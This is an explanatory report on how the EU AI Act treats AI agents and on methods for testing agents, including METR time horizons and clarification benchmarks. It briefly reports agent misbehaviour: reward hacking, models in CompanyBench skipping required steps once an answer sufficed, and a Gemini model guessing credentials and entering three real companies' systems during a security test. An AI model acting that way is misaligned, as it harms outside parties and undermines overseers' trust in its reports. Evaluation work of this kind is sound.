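This boundary can be difficult to draw for expert systems such as MYCIN. People wrote all of MYCIN's roughly 500 rules, but the Commission's examples of AI systems include early expert systems for medical diagnosis. MYCIN presumably differs from the rule-based returns program because it combined its rules into a chain of reasoning for each patient. But the Commission also refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from those that count as AI, so it isn't clear how much chaining a program needs to qualify.

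The Commission gives examples of four kinds of excluded software:

- Basic data processing includes a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month, and a sales dashboard that displays totals without recommending anything.
- Classical heuristics include a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by predefined rules.
- Simple prediction includes using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast, or a support desk's average past resolution time as its next estimate.
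- Aids to mathematical optimisation include machine-learning models that speed up weather simulations or help a satellite network allocate bandwidth.

The Commission accepts that some of this software infers. It excludes the optimisation aids because they don't go beyond basic data processing, and suggests that many years of established use may indicate this. It excludes simple prediction because of its level of performance. These tests are harder to apply than the recital's because they depend on how sophisticated or familiar a technique is.

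The chess example also shows that planning doesn't determine whether a program is an AI system under the Commission's guidance. A chess program that compares future moves is a goal-based agent in Russell and Norvig's sense, but the guidance excludes it. STRIPS also searched ahead, using descriptions written by engineers, and it probably does qualify because the Commission lists symbolic reasoning among AI techniques.

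### The returns systems

The table shows how the Act applies to the thermostat and the five returns systems. The last column shows whether the system must be designed to tell customers they are dealing with AI, a duty that doesn't apply where this is obvious.

| System | AI system under the Act | Must disclose that it is AI |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No |
| 1. Classifier | Normally | No |
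| 2. Rule-based program | Probably not | No |
| 3. Chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Fixed workflow | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Model with tools | Yes | Yes |

The classifier closely resembles one of the Commission's own examples, a spam filter trained on labelled emails. The duty to disclose doesn't apply to it because it doesn't converse with anyone. A developer who built it with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, might argue that the Act doesn't cover it, because the Commission mentions that method in a confusingly worded passage on excluded software.

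The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat "rule-based quick message answers" as non-AI, which supports leaving out the rule-based program. But if the shop replaced its thirty-day rule with one that a training program had learned from past returns, the new program would probably be an AI system, even if it issued the same labels to the same customers.

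The fixed workflow counts as an AI system under Article 3(1) because its language model generates text. It must disclose that it is AI because ordinary code sends that text straight to the customer. This disclosure duty would not apply if an employee properly reviewed each reply and sent it personally. Anthropic and NIST both distinguish this workflow from the model with tools, but Article 3(1) treats them alike.

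### The Commission's answer on agents

The European Commission acknowledges in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an undated answer on its help page for the Act, that people use "AI agent" inconsistently and that the term has no legal definition. Agents are not a separate category under the Act, but the Commission considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "sufficient to cover AI agents".

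In its answer, the Commission sees broad agreement on a working description: an agent receives and processes input from its environment and then takes actions that may affect that environment. This is close to Russell and Norvig's definition and doesn't mention planning. A thermostat fits the description, but that has no legal effect, because the Act applies only to systems that also meet Article 3(1).

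The Commission calls its view preliminary and may develop further strategies if agents create new risks. *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, took much the same position in April 2026. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, was still assessing the risks.

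### Duties and dates

The duties most relevant to agents apply from different dates. Some of those dates changed in July 2026, when the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

- Since 2 February 2025, the Act has prohibited certain practices. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, a ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent followed on 2 December 2026.
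- Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design systems that interact with people to disclose that they are AI. Systems that generate text, images or sound must also mark it in a machine-readable form, with some exceptions.
- From 2 December 2027, stricter requirements will apply to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The original date was August 2026.
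- From 2 August 2028, they will also apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned.

The European Commission adds a disclosure duty specifically for agents, which should reveal that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If the returns model emailed the customer's brother about the kettle, it would have to tell him that it was an AI system acting for the shop. It would not have to disclose anything when filling in a courier's booking form that only software would read.

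Providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact, so the Commission wants them to build in disclosure for every situation where the agent is reasonably likely to encounter a person. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

The lack of a definition of "agent" therefore affects what the fixed workflow must disclose. It must say that it is AI, but whether it must also name the shop depends on whether it is an agent. This hardly matters for an email from the shop's own address, but it would matter much more for a service that telephoned businesses on behalf of thousands of clients.

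### Autonomy and tools in general-purpose models

Most agents contain a general-purpose model, which the Act regulates separately from the system built around it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on another company's model as two regulated objects, the model and the system. The model's developer must supply technical documentation, comply with copyright law and summarise the training data. The company that builds the agent is responsible for the system.

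Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test how they withstand attacks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. The Commission can also designate other models, and it says their autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive".

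The degree of agency therefore matters at this point in the Act, although it doesn't affect whether something is an AI system. A model below the computing threshold could still qualify if it worked unusually well without supervision. But a model's use of tools depends partly on the scaffold that another company puts around it, so the Commission would have to judge what the model could do with tools its developer never supplied.

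Adding a refund tool would not make the kettle shop the provider of a general-purpose model, because a scaffold involves no retraining. Under the Commission's guidance, as Nannini and colleagues explain, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if it retrains the model using more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The shop would still be the provider of the returns system if it developed the system itself and put it into service under its own name.

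### A purpose fixed before the run

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Nannini and colleagues illustrate this with agents of nearly the same design, each a language model that can call tools. Under the Act, an agent that summarises meetings is subject only to transparency rules, while one that screens job applications is high-risk. A customer-service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds is also normally subject only to transparency rules, unless it contributes to decisions about credit or certain kinds of insurance.

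That is simple enough for a classifier, which does one thing, but an agent can choose steps that its provider never described. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle asks to buy a more expensive one in instalments. The returns model searches her past orders for late payments, rates her a poor risk and refuses the request. The shop documented a system for handling returns, but the model arguably evaluated her creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use.

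The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) don't resolve this case. Providers assess a system's intended use before they release it, and a system whose purpose includes no listed use isn't high-risk under Annex III. The shop could therefore argue that it classified its system correctly. An authority might reply that the shop should have foreseen the problem when it gave the model access to payment records.

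General-purpose agent platforms face this problem from the start, because their providers don't know what customers will build. Nannini and colleagues suggest that a provider either exclude sensitive uses, both by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest requirements it can foresee. Under the general part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a disclaimer alone is a poor defence. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the system's purpose.

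Under the draft, adding a human approver doesn't by itself stop a system from being high-risk, so the shop's $50 approval limit would not be enough to avoid that classification. The Commission would also assess linked agents together if they jointly served a high-risk purpose. A recruiter could not avoid the rules by having one agent read applications, another score them and a third write the ranking. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July 2026, so the final version may differ.

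Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. In the instalment case, this would have helped the shop. It could have listed "read payment history" among the agent's tools and asked why a returns agent needed it, even though it could not have predicted every conversation.

The inventory doesn't solve the problem of an agent whose behaviour changes after release. Some changes count as "substantial modification" under the Act, which can bring new obligations, and it may be hard to tell when an agent's adjustments qualify. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour has drifted.

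### Osmond and Jego's survey of definitions

*Mind The Gap*, by Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego, argues that existing definitions are inadequate. It compares eleven legal, policy and industry texts with technical documentation from six AI developers and identifies four recurring errors.

- Anthropomorphism means describing software in terms of human thought. New South Wales, for example, describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn". Osmond and Jego fear that regulators will try to govern a system's judgement when they should examine its code and permissions.
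- Architectural conflation means reserving "agentic AI" for groups of agents, as the European Data Protection Supervisor does.
- The "levels of autonomy" fallacy means treating agency as a position on a scale. They find this in the AI Act, in NIST's 2023 framework and in Singapore's older AI guidance.
- The "learning and memory" myth means confusing stored notes with machine learning. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, and what looks like learning is a program adding old text to the model's input.

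One of the survey's eleven texts is an academic working paper and another is a bank's press release, so it isn't strictly a survey of laws. It also omits the definition of an agent that NIST's CAISI published in January 2026. That definition specifies a model, scaffolding and tools, which is close to what Osmond and Jego want from regulators.

Their objection to mental vocabulary is also hard to sustain, because their proposed definition describes an agentic system as "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". The word "planning" needn't imply human thought, since STRIPS planned too.

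They are right that a rule requiring a new assessment whenever a system "learns" might not work as intended. But stored notes can change a system's behaviour: if the returns model recorded that a certain courier often lost parcels, it might choose another one next month. Adaptiveness in the AI Act concerns whether a system's behaviour changes during use, and Nannini and colleagues count accumulated memory as an example.

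Osmond and Jego also say that the system prompt and tool permissions strictly limit what an agent does. Permissions can do that if the scaffold enforces them in code, but a model may fail to follow a prompt. This distinction mattered in a cybersecurity test that Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. One of Google's Gemini models guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise and entered the systems of three real companies.

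### A change of structure or a matter of degree

The most interesting of the four criticisms concerns levels. Osmond and Jego think a language model becomes an agent when a developer places it in a loop with tools. They consider this different in kind from answering once, however closely a person supervises the system.

We can test this claim with the returns model. If the shop allowed only one call to the model per complaint, the model could request a refund but would never receive the error showing that the customer's card had expired. With two calls, it would receive the error and could try something else. The second call changes the system's structure because it lets the system revise its plan in response to what happened.

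Raising the limit from two calls to twenty doesn't change the structure again, but it lets the model do much more. So does giving a refund tool to a model that could only look up orders, or raising the $50 approval limit to $5,000. The loop is the same in each case, but the possible damage is much greater. Graded accounts such as Chan and colleagues' describe these differences better.

So a structure can be either present or absent, and agents that have it can still differ in how much freedom they have within it. Osmond and Jego partly accept this in practice. They call some systems "highly agentic", say that others have "very limited real-world agency", and refer to Level 3 systems when they warn about safe harbours.

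Having a loop isn't a sufficient test either, because a thermostat has one, and a fixed workflow might retry a failed email until it goes through. The test still needs Anthropic's criterion that the model itself directs the process.

Their criticism of the AI Act on this point is weaker than it looks. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" places chatbots and agents in the same broad category, but it doesn't determine how strictly the Act regulates them. They also argue that the Act has no clear way to assign liability when a company runs someone else's model in a loop and connects it to a database. But as Nannini and colleagues explain, the Act distinguishes the developer of a model from the provider of a system, and the company could be the provider. That distinction gives regulators a starting point, though it doesn't settle who pays for every kind of damage.

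### Whether the law should define agents

Nannini and colleagues see the missing definition as a deliberate choice. A law that describes functions rather than designs needs fewer updates when designs change. If the Act had defined agents in 2024 as language models with tools, developers of a different kind of planner might have fallen outside it. Companies also gain little from relabelling an agent as a "workflow" when their duties depend on how the system is used. An unfair rejection does a job applicant the same harm whether an agent or a classifier made the decision.

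A law built on a general definition can leave out duties that only agents need, though. The chatbot can't spend the shop's money, while the model with tools can issue refunds and read a stranger's address. The Act sets almost the same obligations for both, because neither is normally high-risk. Its transparency rules don't require the shop to limit refunds, keep a record of tool calls or give staff a way to stop a run. Data protection and other laws cover some of the risk, but they don't replace controls designed for agents.

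Technical standards could fill part of this gap. Nannini and colleagues expect the European standard on cybersecurity for high-risk AI to address which permissions an agent should have, as NIST's "least privilege" control does. They also cite a report in which the Future Society, a policy organisation, predicts that the planned standards will not adequately address the risks of agents.

Adding a definition of "agent" to Article 3 would not resolve some of the Act's current difficulties, including the question of when the AI Office's powers begin. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Soares reports that legal experts disagree about how far the Office's powers reach when a model is still in testing, because the Act mainly regulates products that companies have placed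 on the market or put into service.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep the broad definition of an AI system and attach extra duties to specific abilities. For example, the law could require activity logs and a stop mechanism for any AI system that chooses its own sequence of actions and can move money, change records or contact people without approval. This would cover the model with tools but not the chatbot. A court would still have to decide what counts as choosing a sequence, but it could examine the scaffold and the list of tools, which is easier than deciding whether something is an agent.

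## Testing a whole run instead of a single answer

A tester needs only old messages and their correct labels to test the classifier at the returns desk, but needs a simulated shop to test the model with tools, because each action changes what the model should do next. GAO warned in 2025 that many existing ways of evaluating AI don't suit agents, because they ignore how agents interact with other systems. Whether an organisation classes its software as an agent therefore affects what kind of test it builds.

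### Checking labels and rules

Suppose staff have labelled 1,000 old messages, of which 100 ask for a return. The tester runs the classifier on all 1,000 and counts the results in a table called a confusion matrix.

| Label from staff | Classifier's label: "return" | Classifier's label: anything else |
|---|---|---|
| "Return" | 80 | 20 |
| Anything else | 40 | 860 |

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the classifier labels correctly, precision is the share of its "return" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of real returns that it finds:

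$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{80 + 860}{1000} = 94\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{80}{120} \approx 67\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{80}{100} = 80\%.$$

Accuracy is misleading here because most messages aren't about returns. A program that never used the label "return" would be 90 per cent accurate and would miss all 100 customers. The shop has to decide whether wasting staff time on 40 messages is worse than making 20 customers wait. But the test itself is simple, because the order of the messages doesn't matter and one pass through the list is usually enough.

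The rule-based program is even easier to test. Its rule has only two conditions, the thirty-day limit and the list of returnable goods, so there are four combinations to try. The tester would also try orders that are 29 and 30 days old, since programmers often make mistakes at boundaries. These tests show whether the program follows its rule, but not whether the rule is a good one. For example, a kettle bought in mid-November as a Christmas present would already be past the thirty-day limit when its new owner opened it.

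Checking every combination is impractical when a program chains hundreds of rules together. In MYCIN's evaluation, specialists judged its prescriptions instead, though each prescription was still a single answer.

### Building a pretend shop

A test of the model with tools could use the case of the cracked kettle that turned out to be a gift:

1. The tester builds a copy of the shop, with order records, a payment system and a courier's booking page. A second language model plays the customer.
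2. The tester sets the starting state, including the expired card and the brother's address.
3. The agent works until it stops or reaches a limit on time or cost.
4. A program inspects the final state. There should be one replacement kettle on its way to the brother, one courier booked to collect the old kettle from him, and no refund.
5. The program also checks the record of the run, because the final state can't show whether the customer agreed before the agent ordered the replacement.
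6. The tester resets the shop and repeats the test.

Reading only the agent's last message is a poor substitute for the fourth step. In CompanyBench, the AI company Turing's test of office work, models repeatedly stopped once they had the right number, which would have been enough to pass if only the answer were checked. They skipped the messages and task records that they were also supposed to create in other software.

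The agent can also satisfy the checking program without doing the job, for example by closing a complaint without helping the customer. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### The study behind GAO's 30 per cent

GAO reported in 2025 that the best agent in one study could complete only about 30 per cent of software development tasks on its own. GAO didn't name the study, but the figure and wording closely match *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), where the best agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 per cent of 175 tasks.

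The tasks take place in an imaginary software company. The agent has a browser, a code editor and a command line, and it can use the company's internal websites for code, documents, project plans and chat. Language models play its colleagues, each with a name, a role and responsibilities. Some tasks require the agent to ask a colleague for information that the instructions leave out. In a finance task, for example, it has to find the right finance director to settle an ambiguous question.

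Xu and colleagues divided each task into checkpoints worth a certain number of points. Mostly, short programs check them by inspecting files, websites and the agent's actions, but a language model grades work that is too varied for a fixed check. If $F$ is 1 when the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise, its score for the task is

$$S = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times F.$$

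An agent scores 40 per cent for earning eight points out of ten and 100 per cent for earning all ten. Gemini's average score was 39.3 per cent. Given its completion rate, this implies that it earned about 48 per cent of the available points on average, but only about a quarter of them on the tasks it didn't complete, so most of its failures were not near misses.

The company develops software, but the tasks also cover administration, project management and financial analysis, so GAO's description of them as "software development tasks" is too narrow. Xu and colleagues chose the tasks partly from a US government database of occupations. They warn against using the results to predict whether a whole job will disappear.

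The figure is also out of date. An earlier version of *TheAgentCompany* gave the best result as 24 per cent, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figure had already risen once before GAO cited it. No score appears to have been published for any model released in 2026, and as of late May 2026 the benchmark's main code had not changed since November 2025. Other researchers have reused the imaginary company in *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a test with a much larger set of tools. They chose it because its four internal websites allow so many different actions.

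### From single steps to whole runs

A small error rate at each step can add up to a large one over a run. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at another, and nothing repairs an error once it has happened. A run of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 98 per cent per step,

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

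An agent that replans can repair its errors, so the formula underestimates its success rate. If the agent notices and fixes half of its errors, its effective success rate rises to 99 per cent per step, and it completes about 61 per cent of fifty-step runs. If it fixes nine out of ten, it completes about 90 per cent. In the kettle run, the model first planned to refund a card that had expired, but the run still ended well. A tester who graded each step separately would have marked the model down for that plan, even though the error did not harm the customer.

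Errors also tend to come in groups. If the model misreads the address, it may send the courier, the new kettle and the email to the wrong person. The same number of errors then affects fewer runs, which is another reason the formula is too pessimistic. But replanning can't undo everything, since the shop can't cancel a parcel that has already arrived. The tester therefore has to measure success over whole runs rather than calculate it from individual steps.

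A similar calculation applies to repeated runs. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on each run, it will succeed four times in a row only about 41 per cent of the time, because $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. A short test could miss this unreliability, since the same agent would pass ten trials out of ten about 11 per cent of the time.

Real agents' chances of success vary from task to task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes how an agent using GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

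Suppose it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, which makes its overall success rate 50 per cent. If a tester picked one task at random and ran it four times, the chance of four successes would be

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 1 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0.5^4 \approx 0.35.$$

If every task had a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of succeeding on all four attempts would be only $0.5^4 \approx 0.06$. The average is the same for both agents, but the shop would want to know which one it had. If all the failures involved gifts, staff could handle the gifts and leave everything else to the agent, but if the failures were scattered at random, they would have to check every case.

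### The scaffold and the budget

A test of an agent measures the model together with its scaffold and its budget. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues showed in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that a score can be misleading when the cost is left out. They re-ran three elaborate agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. When a model's code failed the example tests, these agents had the model debug it, explore alternatives or write a reflection on what had gone wrong.

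Kapoor and colleagues compared elaborate coding agents with a much simpler method they called "warming". If the code failed, they ran the same model again, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50 per cent more, and the third cost over 50 times more. Nobody had adequately tested whether trying again would do as well as planning and reflection, which researchers had widely credited for the agents' success. Planning may still help with harder programming problems.

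Retrying works for programming because the example tests identify a good answer and a failed attempt does no harm. The returns agent can't make five attempts and keep the best one, because each attempt could send the customer another kettle. A score that depends on retries is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do in a shop, even if the shop can afford the retries.

Some current leaderboards list the cost beside the score. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks at a computer's command line, also lists the model's effort setting. In mid-2026, one entry scored 78.0 per cent at a cost of about $494, and another scored 76.2 per cent for $198. The margins of error overlap, so the extra $296 may not have improved performance. A third entry, at the highest effort setting, cost about $600 and scored only 68.9 per cent.

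SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, has a leaderboard on which every model uses the same simple scaffold. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a fresh run of current models that didn't rely on their developers' own reports. METR instead tries each model on a few practice tasks before choosing a scaffold to suit it. A shared scaffold makes models easier to compare, while a tailored one gives a better measure of what a model can do. Neither measures how well a particular shop's agent works, because the shop has its own prompt, tools and spending limits.

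The scaffold doesn't always make much difference. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR moved its tests to new software, two of five models did significantly worse on the old set of tasks. One of them, OpenAI's o3, fell from an estimated 94 minutes to 78 on METR's scale of task length. But on a larger set of tasks, o3's results under the two set-ups were almost identical, at 116 and 119 minutes.

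### METR's time horizon

The time-horizon scale measures how difficult a task an agent can complete. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long an agent can work alone, though people often misread it that way.

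METR estimates a time horizon as follows:

1. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. It runs the agent six times on each task, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process.
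3. Programs and people look for reward hacking, and reviewers correct the scores.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. If $t$ is the time a human needs and $h$ is the time horizon, it can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The fitted values of $h$ and $\beta$ are those that best match the agent's successes and failures. When $t = h$, the probability of success is one half. $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour one. A company that needs reliable work would therefore learn more from the 80 per cent horizon, which METR also publishes.

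The estimates have become less precise as models have improved. The first three rows below come from METR, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50 per cent time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
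| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

A curve can show where success falls off only if the models fail some tasks, and the best models failed few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. This makes small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

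The human times are uncertain as well, because METR averages only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of that analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single figure. The trend still depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

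Equal ratios on the scale can represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found that tasks of two to thirty minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

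METR published new results in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at the kinds of work involved in AI research, and that this progress is becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

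Programs can't easily score work of that kind, so people had to judge some of it. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

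Data from companies' own work suggests a similar gap. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with others' extrapolations of time horizons from benchmark scores. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. This comparison is a stronger objection to the extrapolations than to METR's measurements, which METR says apply to tidy, self-contained tasks. But it is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can do any job that takes a person 12 hours.

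### What each definition requires of a test

Each definition of an agent calls for a different test.

| What makes a system an agent | What the test has to include | Example from the returns desk |
|---|---|---|
| It senses and acts to reach goals (ISO/IEC) | An environment and a measure of success | Did the right parcel reach the right address? |
| It makes and adjusts plans (GAO) | A change after the system has begun | The courier cancels a booking halfway through the run |
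| It joins a generative model to a scaffold (NIST) | The exact combination that people will use | The shop repeats the test after changing the model or adding a tool |
| It is a general-purpose model with tools (Staufer and colleagues) | Tasks from several domains | The same agent handles a return, a spreadsheet and a travel booking |

The rule-based program could do well on the first kind of test, since sending the right label requires no plan. The second kind separates the fixed workflow from the model with tools, provided the test includes enough surprising cases. Suppose the workflow handles 98 per cent of ordinary cases correctly and no surprising ones, while the model handles 90 per cent of ordinary cases and 60 per cent of surprising ones. If 5 per cent of the test cases are surprising, the workflow scores about 93 per cent and the model 89. If 20 per cent are surprising, the model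 scores about 84 per cent and the workflow 78. Their scores are equal when about 12 per cent of cases are surprising.

A tester can therefore reverse the ranking by changing the mix of cases. The fairest mix for choosing a product is the one the shop's customers produce. To find out whether a system can replan, though, the tester should report results on the surprising cases separately, because an average would hide them.

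Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its test material should differ from what its developers worked with. New complaints may be enough to test the returns agent, but a general-purpose agent should face new kinds of task, since its developers could have tuned its scaffold to the familiar ones without meaning to.

All of these tests are easier when the tester knows what counts as success. Xu and colleagues wrote their instructions so that a human worker wouldn't need to ask the user for more information, which avoids most of the difficulty of an open goal.

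### Human checkpoints

Organisations that use agents seem to prefer work that they can check. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) describes OECD interviews with practitioners at 25 organisations in 11 countries, including AI developers, businesses, public bodies and universities. Agentic AI here means several coordinated agents, and none of the organisations reported giving it unrestricted autonomy. They used it mainly for structured tasks whose results they could validate and whose errors were limited or reversible. Many let agents work alone up to a set point, where a person had to review or approve the work.

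Twenty-five organisations can't represent everyone who uses agents, and some may have been reluctant to admit to loose supervision. But the arithmetic of long runs shows why checkpoints are attractive. The agent that succeeds at 98 per cent of its steps and never repairs its own errors completes only 36 per cent of fifty-step runs. If a reviewer inspected its work after every ten steps, caught every error, and made it redo any stretch that contained one, the agent would need about 1.2 attempts per stretch on average, because each attempt succeeds 82 per cent of the time. It would finish the whole job in about 61 steps on average.

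If a reviewer checks the agent's work at checkpoints, the organisation also has to test the reviewer. A tester could plant errors in the work, such as a courier booking with the wrong address, and count how many the reviewer catches. The calculation also assumes that the agent can redo the work between checkpoints without any lasting effects from the first attempt, which is true for a draft email but not for a kettle that has already left the warehouse.

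## Tests in which the goal is left partly open

Most tests of agents leave the steps open but define success exactly. SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, scores a repair by running unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. Someone has to write these checks in advance, so automatic scoring shows how well an agent works out the steps, but very little about how it handles a vague request like "sort this out for the customer".

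Testers can score an agent on a partly open goal in two ways. They can write out the full goal and hide part of it from the agent, which keeps the scoring automatic. Or they can set a task without fully defining success and ask people to judge the results.

### Removing details from software problems

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) hid part of the goal. It started from 500 SWE-bench problems that human reviewers had found clear enough to solve. Each is a real request to fix or change one of 12 Python projects. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote every request as a summary that kept the technical terms but lost much of the detail, especially code and error messages. The unit tests stayed the same, so the tester still knew exactly what counted as success.

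Six models attempted the problems under three conditions:

- In the "full" condition, the model received the original request and could not ask questions.
- In the "hidden" condition, it received only the summary and could not ask questions.
- In the "interaction" condition, it received the summary and a prompt that required it to question a simulated user. GPT-4o played this user. It had the original request and the names of the files that needed changing, and it replied "I don't have that information" to anything else.

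Asking helped every model. The largest improvement over the hidden condition was 74 per cent, which would take an agent from solving 20 problems in a hundred to solving about 35. But no model did as well as it had with the original request. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its full-condition score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 up to 80 per cent, Deepseek-v2 59 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B 54 per cent. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the test's design is now more useful than the scores.

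The simulated user could tell the model what the repaired program should do and which file to edit. These correspond closely to the goal and the means, since an agent can find the file by searching the code. Deepseek-v2 solved 13 per cent of the problems on which it obtained file locations and 5 per cent of the others. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67 and 61 per cent. Deepseek-v2, the weaker model, seems to have needed help with the means as well as the goal, although the models chose when to ask, so the two groups of problems may have differed in difficulty. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it had the locations, and often searched the code for them anyway.

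### Noticing that something is missing

In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues made questions optional. They gave each model either the original request or the summary and recorded whether it asked anything. They tried three prompts, ranging from telling the model that it could ask if anything was unclear to telling it that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Mild prompt: didn't ask when details were missing | Mild prompt: asked when nothing was missing | Strong prompt: didn't ask when details were missing | Strong prompt: asked when nothing was missing |
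|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If $m$ is the rate of missed questions and $u$ the rate of unnecessary ones, and the two kinds of request are equally common, a model's accuracy is

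$$1 - \frac{m + u}{2}.$$

Qwen 3 Coder never asked for clarification, so it scored 50 per cent. Llama asked almost every time under the strong prompt and also scored about 50 per cent. A shop would find both agents annoying, for opposite reasons, but could not tell them apart by accuracy alone.

The prompt mattered nearly as much as the model. When encouraged more strongly to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 almost never failed to ask a needed one, but it also asked many pointless ones. The same encouragement made Deepseek-v2 ask less. These results therefore may not apply to a product with different instructions, such as GitHub's unsupervised mode.

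The experiment may also be unfair to careful agents, because it counted only questions in the first three turns. Vijayvargiya and colleagues reason that models rarely recover if they don't engage early. But they also found that the two Claude Sonnet models, when required to ask, tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find. In the kettle run, the model looked up the order before it asked the customer anything. If it had asked first, it might have offered her a refund the shop couldn't pay.

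### Simulated customers

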